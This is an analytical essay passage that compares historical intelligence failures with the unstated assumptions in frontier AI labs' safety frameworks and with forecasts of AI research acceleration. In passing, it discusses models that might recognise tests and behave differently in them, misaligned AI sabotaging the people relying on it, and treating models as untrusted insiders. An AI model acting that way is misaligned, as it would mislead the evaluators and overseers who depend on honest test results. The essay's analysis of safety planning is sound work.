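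A few junior people did take the plan seriously. "V.", a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had followed Hamas's training and warned that its forces were rehearsing the plan. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email she sent shortly before the attack, in which she called it "no longer a plan only on paper", and a lieutenant colonel's response to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

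Her superiors had some reasons to doubt her. She never said when the attack would come, she had been warning about it since 2022 without anything happening, and her unit's job was to collect intelligence, not to interpret it. In April 2023 military intelligence had itself warned of danger from Gaza, and when no attack came, officers concluded that this warning and others like it were false alarms. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel later learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had nearly invaded three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, so the April 2023 warning had been close to right.

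Between the evening of 5 October 2023 and two hours before Hamas attacked, 45 Israeli SIM cards came into use in Gaza. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, recognised that this could point to an offensive, but agents dismissed the sign because about as many cards had come into use at the same time a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025). Egypt's past exercises had reassured Israeli analysts in the same way in 1973, and NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings because shuttles had flown safely with them.

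Investigators disagree about the main cause of the October 7 surprise. Hanauer and Connell, of the US Institute for Defense Analyses, call it largely a failure of leadership, because junior analysts had connected the evidence and leaders would not look at it. In November 2025, a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman named six causes. Lappin says in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* that failures to perceive the reality of Gaza and Hamas led the list. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Roni Numa, the retired general who headed the inquiry into the handling of the plan, blames reliance on technology.

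None of the military's inquiries cover the politicians. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister at the time, long opposed an independent state commission (Al-Monitor, *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, 2026). A bill to create one passed its first vote in parliament by 65 to 50 on 25 November 2026 and faces three more readings (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, 2026). Any account of who held the assumption, and why, is therefore still provisional.

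| Case | Assumption | Contrary evidence | Who held it | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Japan would strike in Southeast Asia, not Hawaii | Intercepted messages, including a request for ships' positions | Officials in Washington, commanders in Hawaii | Signals lost among noise |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Egypt would wait for more air power, and Syria for Egypt | Record build-up on both fronts, warning reports | Military intelligence, then everyone who relied on it | A rigid belief, an unfounded promise of warning, a single evaluator |
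| Iraq's weapons, 2002 | Iraq was hiding weapons and rebuilding its programmes | Tubes that matched rockets, doubts about Curveball | Most American agencies, other major services | Groupthink (Senate); a hypothesis that hardened (Robb-Silberman) |
| Hamas attack, 2023 | Hamas was deterred and preferred governing to war | The attack plan, Hamas's exercises, junior analysts' warnings | Military, Shin Bet and political leaders | Deep beliefs about Gaza that nobody questioned |

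More spying would probably have helped most in Iraq, where the agencies had very little information of their own. In 1941, 1973 and 2023, somebody in government already had important evidence.

### Making imagination routine

The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found a "failure of imagination". Its 2004 report noted that bureaucracies are not known for imagination, and proposed making its use routine. The commissioners described a method that the American government had developed after Pearl Harbor, which was to think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify the signs that would precede the most dangerous kinds, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences. They concluded that nobody had really tried this method on hijacked aircraft used as weapons before the 2001 attacks, so the method itself had not failed.

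Hamas's 2023 attack makes this remedy look incomplete. An Israeli military official said in February 2025, "We did not even imagine such a scenario" (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). But Israel had had a copy of Hamas's plan for years and did not believe the scenario was likely enough to prepare for.

### Are such failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 essay that intelligence failures are inevitable, because the usual remedies either take up too much of leaders' time or create new problems as they solve old ones. If analysts always assume the worst, they raise constant alarms and waste money. If several agencies argue their views before a leader, the leader may pick the most welcome one, but merging the agencies removes dissent. A permanent devil's advocate becomes a ritual that people learn to ignore.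 Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the paradox in Betts's work that failures will keep happening even though accurate signals are already somewhere in the system before every major one.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a neighbour masses troops on the border four times a year, and over ten years one of these 40 build-ups is a real attack. An intelligence service that warns every time gives 39 false alarms. A stricter standard of evidence might cut these to about four, but with, say, a 30% chance of missing the attack. If warned troops can repel an attack with no harm beyond that of mobilising, the stricter standard is better unless a surprise attack does more than about 118 times as much harm as a mobilisation. Neither standard eliminates both false alarms and the risk of a missed attack. The calculation also assumes that soldiers respond to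 the fortieth alarm as promptly as the first, which the experience in Hawaii makes doubtful. Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyses an analyst's related choice between alerting a leader now and waiting for more information.

The cases give Betts a good deal of support. American analysts underestimated Iraq before 1991, learned from that mistake, and then overestimated it. After 1973 Israel strengthened its other intelligence services so that it would not rely only on the military's assessments. According to The Jerusalem Post, this went too far in 2012, when the Shin Bet became the only service running human spies in Gaza. By 2023 Israel had several services that evaluated intelligence, but they shared one assumption, and the military's devil's advocate office was small and almost powerless. A Federation of American Scientists review of Betts's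 2007 book adds an example about secrecy. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was exposed as a Russian spy, the remedy was for agencies to share less information with each other, and after 2001 it was to share more.

Some of the errors, though, had easy remedies that carried no obvious risk of causing the opposite error. American agencies used information from a source they already knew was a fabricator, because they had no uniform rule for recalling his reports. Israeli officers could have told their chief of staff about an invasion plan, and given the 2018 version to whoever was reading the 2022 one. Planning to hold the line without reservists would have taken some resources in 1973, but Israel could have done it without predicting the war. Betts is probably right that no reform will eliminate surprise, but much can still be done to make particular surprises rarer or less damaging. We can't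 tell from four famous failures how often ordinary precautions have already done this.

### An adversary who deceives

An intelligence service studies people who are trying to mislead it. Hamas stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another militant group, in August 2022 and May 2023, and Israeli analysts took this as proof that it was deterred. Hamas also let Israel's electronic surveillance pick up reassuring signs while it used older methods to pass on its real plans. Analysts can do everything well and still be wrong when the enemy has created part of their evidence.

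A frontier lab mostly faces its own technology and its rivals. Rivals keep secrets and sometimes exaggerate, but they seldom gain from pretending to be weak for long. A lab can also examine its own model in ways that no Israeli analyst could examine the Egyptian general staff, because it can copy the model and put it through the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time. But if a model learns to recognise tests and behave differently in them, it becomes more like an adversary, and a run of good results could be as misleading as Hamas's restraint.

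The lab also controls much of the timing. Israel could not postpone the attack while V. and her superiors discussed it further, but a lab that is unsure about a new model can usually keep it from customers, or off its own servers, until it knows more. It may lose sales to a rival while it waits.

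## Which futures do AI developers' safety plans take for granted?

Frontier labs publish a good deal about how they intend to keep AI safe, so outsiders can look for a lab's default future in its own documents. Labs argue for some of their assumptions at length and mention others in passing, with little or no argument. They never write down the rest, so readers have to infer them from how a lab's safety plan works, as with the invented lab whose rule covered only public releases.

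### OpenAI's continuous path to AGI

Several labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's web page *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by early March 2025, describes a change in how the company expects AGI to arrive. OpenAI used to picture a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

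OpenAI bases its release policy on the expectation that progress toward AGI will be continuous. If AGI came in one jump, researchers would learn little about it from today's models and could at most practice by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI says this is why it initially held back GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But if progress is continuous, the company can learn how to make the next model safe by releasing the current one and seeing what happens. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

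Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 release and disputes this history. He said that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was already iterative deployment, and that none of it depended on expecting AGI to be sudden (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He was more worried that if staff remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, they may demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they delay anything. Israeli officers drew a similar lesson from a false alarm in April 2023.

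In a 2023 post, OpenAI had already described the first AGI as a point along a continuum, so the change seems less recent than a reader might suppose. OpenAI expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly, and said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The later page also allows for keeping a risky model in secure settings or limiting it to trusted users.

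The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, published a staff member's reply titled *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The response points out that in AI forecasting, "continuous" means only that progress follows the trend extrapolated from the past, and that trend can be extremely steep. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. Such an upheaval would not be manageable just because it was predictable.

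In the reply, MIRI's author also objects to OpenAI's hope of using more capable AI to help control still more capable AI, an approach OpenAI concedes is "not yet proven". The author thinks a company should have to show that such a plan is safe before going ahead with it.

Besides continuity, iterative deployment needs small steps between releases, and people have to notice any harm while it is still minor enough to correct. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that the method works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes. He was not convinced that OpenAI's models would differ so little. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Its only real argument for continuity on the page is that models have grown steadily more useful over the years.

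The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, finds two further assumptions that OpenAI never states. The first is that AI will remain a tool under human direction. Mowshowitz argues that competition will push companies to remove people from any process they slow down. The second is that ordinary economic life will survive, so that savings still buy things and people still have basic rights. He supports iterative deployment for now, provided that a company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

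### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Google DeepMind has given the fullest account of its assumptions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity, and give evidence for five assumptions behind it:

- Companies will go on building frontier models in the current way, by using more computing power and data and better algorithms.
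- AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the most capable people.
- Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that does research could speed up AI research, and so set off runaway growth.
- General abilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort grow. The paper's name for this is approximate continuity.

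Shah and colleagues describe two ways the assumption about current methods could fail. If those methods stopped producing progress, much of the plan's research would lose its relevance, but AI would stop getting more dangerous, so they think the plan would "fail relatively gracefully". If a different kind of AI replaced the current one, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and the company would have to fundamentally rethink its approach. They think a replacement is unlikely because no rival method shows similar promise and because so much money and expertise is committed to the present one.

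The paper doesn't explain what would follow if the assumptions about the human level, timing or acceleration were wrong. The consequences would probably be small, since each assumption is a reason to prepare for something that might happen. If AI stopped at the human level, for example, the company would have built unneeded tools for supervising superhuman systems. Timing is a partial exception. Because AGI might come soon, Shah and colleagues concentrate on safeguards that fit existing models and leave out research that could take many years. If AGI is twenty years away, some of that slower research might have made it safer.

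Their case for acceleration relies partly on a model from economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the amount of research effort. The model's equation for the growth rate of *A* is:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software means more research effort, so *I* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

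Runaway growth therefore requires the ratio λ/β to be above 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas, including computer vision, the middle estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also overestimates growth by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by leaving out any growth in the stock of computers. The plan requires only that acceleration be plausible, and the evidence is enough to show that.

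### How much depends on continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on the assumption of approximate continuity. Under this assumption, the company can test its methods on each model and correct them before the next, and can put off some dangers, such as those from superintelligence, until researchers know more. Shah and colleagues say that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, a major unforeseen problem would be very likely. Less predictable progress would require wider safety margins, and beyond some point adequate protection would become impractical.

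The plan can accommodate sudden gains in a model's abilities if they are rare, affect only narrow skills, and don't take the model from incapable to reliable in one jump.

Shah and colleagues present fairly good evidence that jumps are unusual. They cite research that found large discontinuities to be rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Average scores across many tests are also roughly predictable, although in one study predictions for models with ten times the computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. They looked for tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to above 90% in one step, and found only a few. One was a set of mathematical word problems that GPT-3 learned to solve. That jump came with more than ten times the training computation, a bigger increase than most new models get.

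Some apparent jumps in capability come from the way researchers score a test. If a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only by getting all ten right, raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success on the whole task from about 11% to 60% (0.8^10 and 0.95^10). The gain looks more sudden in the whole-task score than in the accuracy on each step. But an attacker who needs all ten steps to work cares about the whole task. Shah and colleagues make a similar point, and add that choosing the smoother measure after seeing the jump may itself be hindsight bias.

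The assumption also concerns inputs, not calendar time. Suppose a tenfold increase in inputs raises a model's score on a hacking test from 40% to 60%. If human researchers need two years to achieve that increase in inputs and automated researchers need two months, progress is equally continuous either way. But a company that takes six months to strengthen its security would be ready in time only if the researchers were human.

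Google DeepMind's plan assumes that AI will do much of the safety work too. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near future, because both involve tasks like running experiments and building datasets. They find the longer term hard to predict. They give this expectation much less support than the continuity assumption, but if acceleration happens, the plan depends just as heavily on both. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the paper, calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell".

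### Anthropic's three scenarios

By contrast, *Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes three scenarios instead of assuming how hard safety will be. In the optimistic scenario, the methods available at the time are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but extensive scientific and engineering work could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and persuade the world to stop developing it.

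Spreading its research over these possibilities protected Anthropic against misjudging how hard the problem is, but less against misjudging how others would act. Its plan for the pessimistic scenario works only if companies and governments respond to the evidence, and its safety framework, published later in 2023, relied on a similar hope.

### What the frameworks leave unsaid

Labs tend to argue about the future in essays and research papers, and their safety frameworks leave more of the assumptions unstated.

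One assumption is that the next serious danger will fall into a domain the plan already lists, or that somebody will notice the danger in time to add it. A list is unavoidable, because testers need something to test for. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four domains: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (AI that might sabotage the people relying on it), and the automation of research. Cyberattack has no row of its own, although Anthropic's regular Risk Reports can cover other threats.

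In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% on finding previously unknown kinds of risk, where 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the practice and 10% means that it barely does. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teams might come across new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for looking for them.

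The overall scores were low too. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while Google DeepMind scored 20% and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so existing methods could have made up much of the shortfall. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard, based on industries with decades of experience, and awarded points for describing a process, not for doing it well. They also work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of third-placed G42. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

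The frameworks also assume that tests will show when a model has become dangerous. A capability threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic now openly doubts this assumption. In explaining version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have helped, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

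Thresholds for automated research have been just as hard to apply. Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

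Anthropic has also stated an assumption without arguing for it. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the required safety margin. The policy then required a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because, at that time, "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". Google DeepMind defended the same belief over several pages. By August 2026 Anthropic was treating it more cautiously, and the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

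Another structural assumption is that a lab mainly needs to control a model at release. OpenAI's iterative deployment encourages this view, because the company expects to learn most from public use of its models, although it also tests them during training. Google DeepMind's plan against misuse focuses on keeping dangerous abilities away from outsiders. Its plan against misaligned AI is broader and treats the model as an untrusted insider whose access the company should limit.

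Anthropic's current policy covers some models that the public never sees, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. When Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This informs outsiders of a danger but doesn't prevent it, since the model may already be in use. Other documents suggest Anthropic does more than publish these analyses. Its August report has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of how well it can oversee and interrupt its AI agents.

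Labs also expect to have safeguards ready in time. Shah and colleagues say that a company can prepare them "on appropriate timescales", based on forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold, so a bad forecast could make the safeguards late. Some evidence supports the labs' expectation. Anthropic activated its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and found them affordable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company also built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards nearly three months ahead of a January 2027 deadline. But Anthropic picks goals that it considers achievable. It cited a judgment by the research organisation RAND that the most demanding level of security, meant to keep the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible".

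### Anthropic stops relying on its rivals

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment had no exception for competition. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a more flexible policy.

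Anthropic had found the promise easier to make because it hoped it would not have to act alone for long. It expected other companies to copy its policy, which would start a "race to the top". It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade companies and governments to act, and that governments would be helping to implement the most expensive safeguards by the time those were needed.

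Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish them. Anthropic changed the policy anyway and gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to convince anyone else of the danger, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic could have redefined those levels to make them easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's intent.

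It also argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

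To illustrate this argument with invented figures, suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe next year and a careless lab has a 5% chance. If both carry on, the total risk is about 6%. If the careful lab pauses, the total falls to 5%, unless its absence makes the careless lab more dangerous. A pause is therefore harmful only if it raises the careless lab's risk by about a percentage point or more. It might raise that risk if the careful lab's research and example restrain everyone else, or lower it if the careful lab's progress was what kept its rival racing. Anthropic's argument depends on the first effect being larger, but nobody has measured either.

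The new policy keeps a few commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate its research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. Neither commitment applies when a rival is close behind and its precautions are weak or unknown, which is likely to be common. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in such cases.

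Critics think this leaves too much to the company's judgment. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if each company measures its risk against its competitors', standards could weaken across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind.

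The change is a rare case of a lab publicly identifying a failed assumption and rewriting its plan. Anthropic's own commitments no longer assume that its rivals will show restraint, but the company hasn't given up on collective action. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends heavily on which safeguards developers choose and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

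### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Where found | How explicit | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities grow smoothly with computing power, data and research | Google DeepMind's paper, OpenAI's page, Anthropic's 2024 log entry | Argued at length by Google DeepMind, briefly by OpenAI, asserted by Anthropic | A large, general jump with no matching rise in inputs |
| Current methods remain dominant | Google DeepMind's paper | Stated and argued | A different kind of AI overtaking the present one |
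| AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research | Google DeepMind's paper | Stated with a short argument, for the near term only | Automated researchers that are much better at building models than at making them safe |
| Lessons from one release apply to the next | OpenAI's page | Stated with little argument | A new model whose failures don't resemble the last one's |
| Serious dangers fall into listed domains | All three labs' frameworks | Implied | Severe harm of a kind that no list includes |
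| Tests show when a model is dangerous | All three labs' frameworks | Implied by the use of thresholds; Anthropic now doubts it openly | Ambiguous results, or a model that behaves differently in tests |
| Release is the main point of control | OpenAI's iterative deployment, Google DeepMind's misuse plan | Implied; Anthropic's policy now covers some internal models | Serious harm from a model in internal use |
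| Safeguards will be ready in time | Google DeepMind's paper, Anthropic's policy | Stated with little argument | A model reaching a threshold earlier than forecast |
| Rivals will take similar precautions | Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Stated as a hope | A capable rival that carries on without safeguards |

An entry of "implied" in the table describes a company's document, not what its staff have thought about. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in research published in 2022. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for such work only if it also appeared in the framework, because they couldn't tell whether the company still did it. Anthropic's August 2026 report also defends the claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient", so somebody there has asked whether the list of dangers is complete, at least for misaligned AI. Labs have ordinary reasons to leave such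 things out of a framework, including secrecy and fear of legal liability.

A written commitment can be just as misleading. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

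## Did AI developers foresee the pace of progress?

Labs time their safeguards using forecasts of how fast their models will improve. Forecasts from the past two years suggest that the heads of AI companies expected fast progress, while almost everyone else expected progress to be slower than it was. This contradicts a common complaint that labs fail to foresee fast progress because they have grown used to steady progress and plan for more of it.

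### Who was too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. He checked the figures in his own March 2025 article, then the formal forecasts that he and others had made for a panel called LEAP. The others included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events).

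| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
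| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. That can be three times as long as they predicted, so "slightly" somewhat understates their optimism.

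Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, and he explains why they still fell short. Epoch AI, a research group, has documented that progress clearly accelerated from 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and four doublings take a score from 2% to 32%. Someone who expects two more points each time would forecast only 10%.

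His timing makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. He wrote in October 2026 about many forecasts for the end of that year. By then, forecasts that were too low could already have failed, while those that were too high still had two months to come true. His own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by December, may still prove too high. Most of the measures are also tests with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now.

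AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades company leaders more harshly. Of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, only one came true. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts any that come true a few months late as misses. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing a "large majority" of the code that the company put into use. Amodei was therefore early, at least about his own company, while Musk was further off. All three expected too much, so slow progress was not their default future.

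### The commercial interest in fast progress

Leaders of AI companies have a reason to predict fast progress whether or not they believe in it, because such predictions attract investors, customers and staff. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic is offering investors the same acceleration that it describes elsewhere as a danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic also warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

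This is a good reason to discount what leaders say, and many outsiders evidently did, but it would have been a mistake to discount it entirely. Todd's comparison doesn't depend on anyone's motives because it compares predictions with what happened. Some of the accuracy may come from the companies' own spending, since a leader who predicts fast progress and then raises billions to pursue it helps make the prediction come true.

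### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders can score models on public benchmarks, but they can't see how fast a lab's research is going. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine the pace of its research. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and headcount, but they did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment.

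In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

Part of the evidence is a composite benchmark score for Anthropic's models, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's progress was slow for a period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

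METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR admitted readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

AI's share of the speed-up is even less certain. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as an explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

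To double the overall pace of AI progress, researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and better software. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress with no extra computing power for experiments takes nine times the labour (3²). Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now around ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12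 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, but on Cotra's arithmetic they are at least compatible with a doubled pace.

### One number that moved a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Progress was initially slower than in the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

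On 10 November, five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

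METR's assessment was the biggest reason. The group calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4% in even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model. In the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong.

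The new forecast depends heavily on METR's guess about how much of the 0.9 gain in the benchmark measure was due to AI. If AI was responsible for 80% of the gain, the speed-up is about 1.7. If it was responsible for only half, the speed-up is about 1.45, and the August forecast was less badly wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check which estimate is closer to the truth.

### A threshold for what the company expects

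Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic sees or expects to see its models' overall abilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

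Including the word "expect" in a threshold means that a forecast is enough to trigger it, whereas a threshold that covers only what a company has observed can't be triggered until the speed-up has happened and someone has measured it.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the speedup was less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

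A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The number was defensible, but the public wording made it seem more clearly below the threshold than it was. A company also has an interest in reporting a figure below the threshold, because that causes less trouble, although a sales pitch would favor a higher one. Nothing METR published shows that this interest affected the wording.

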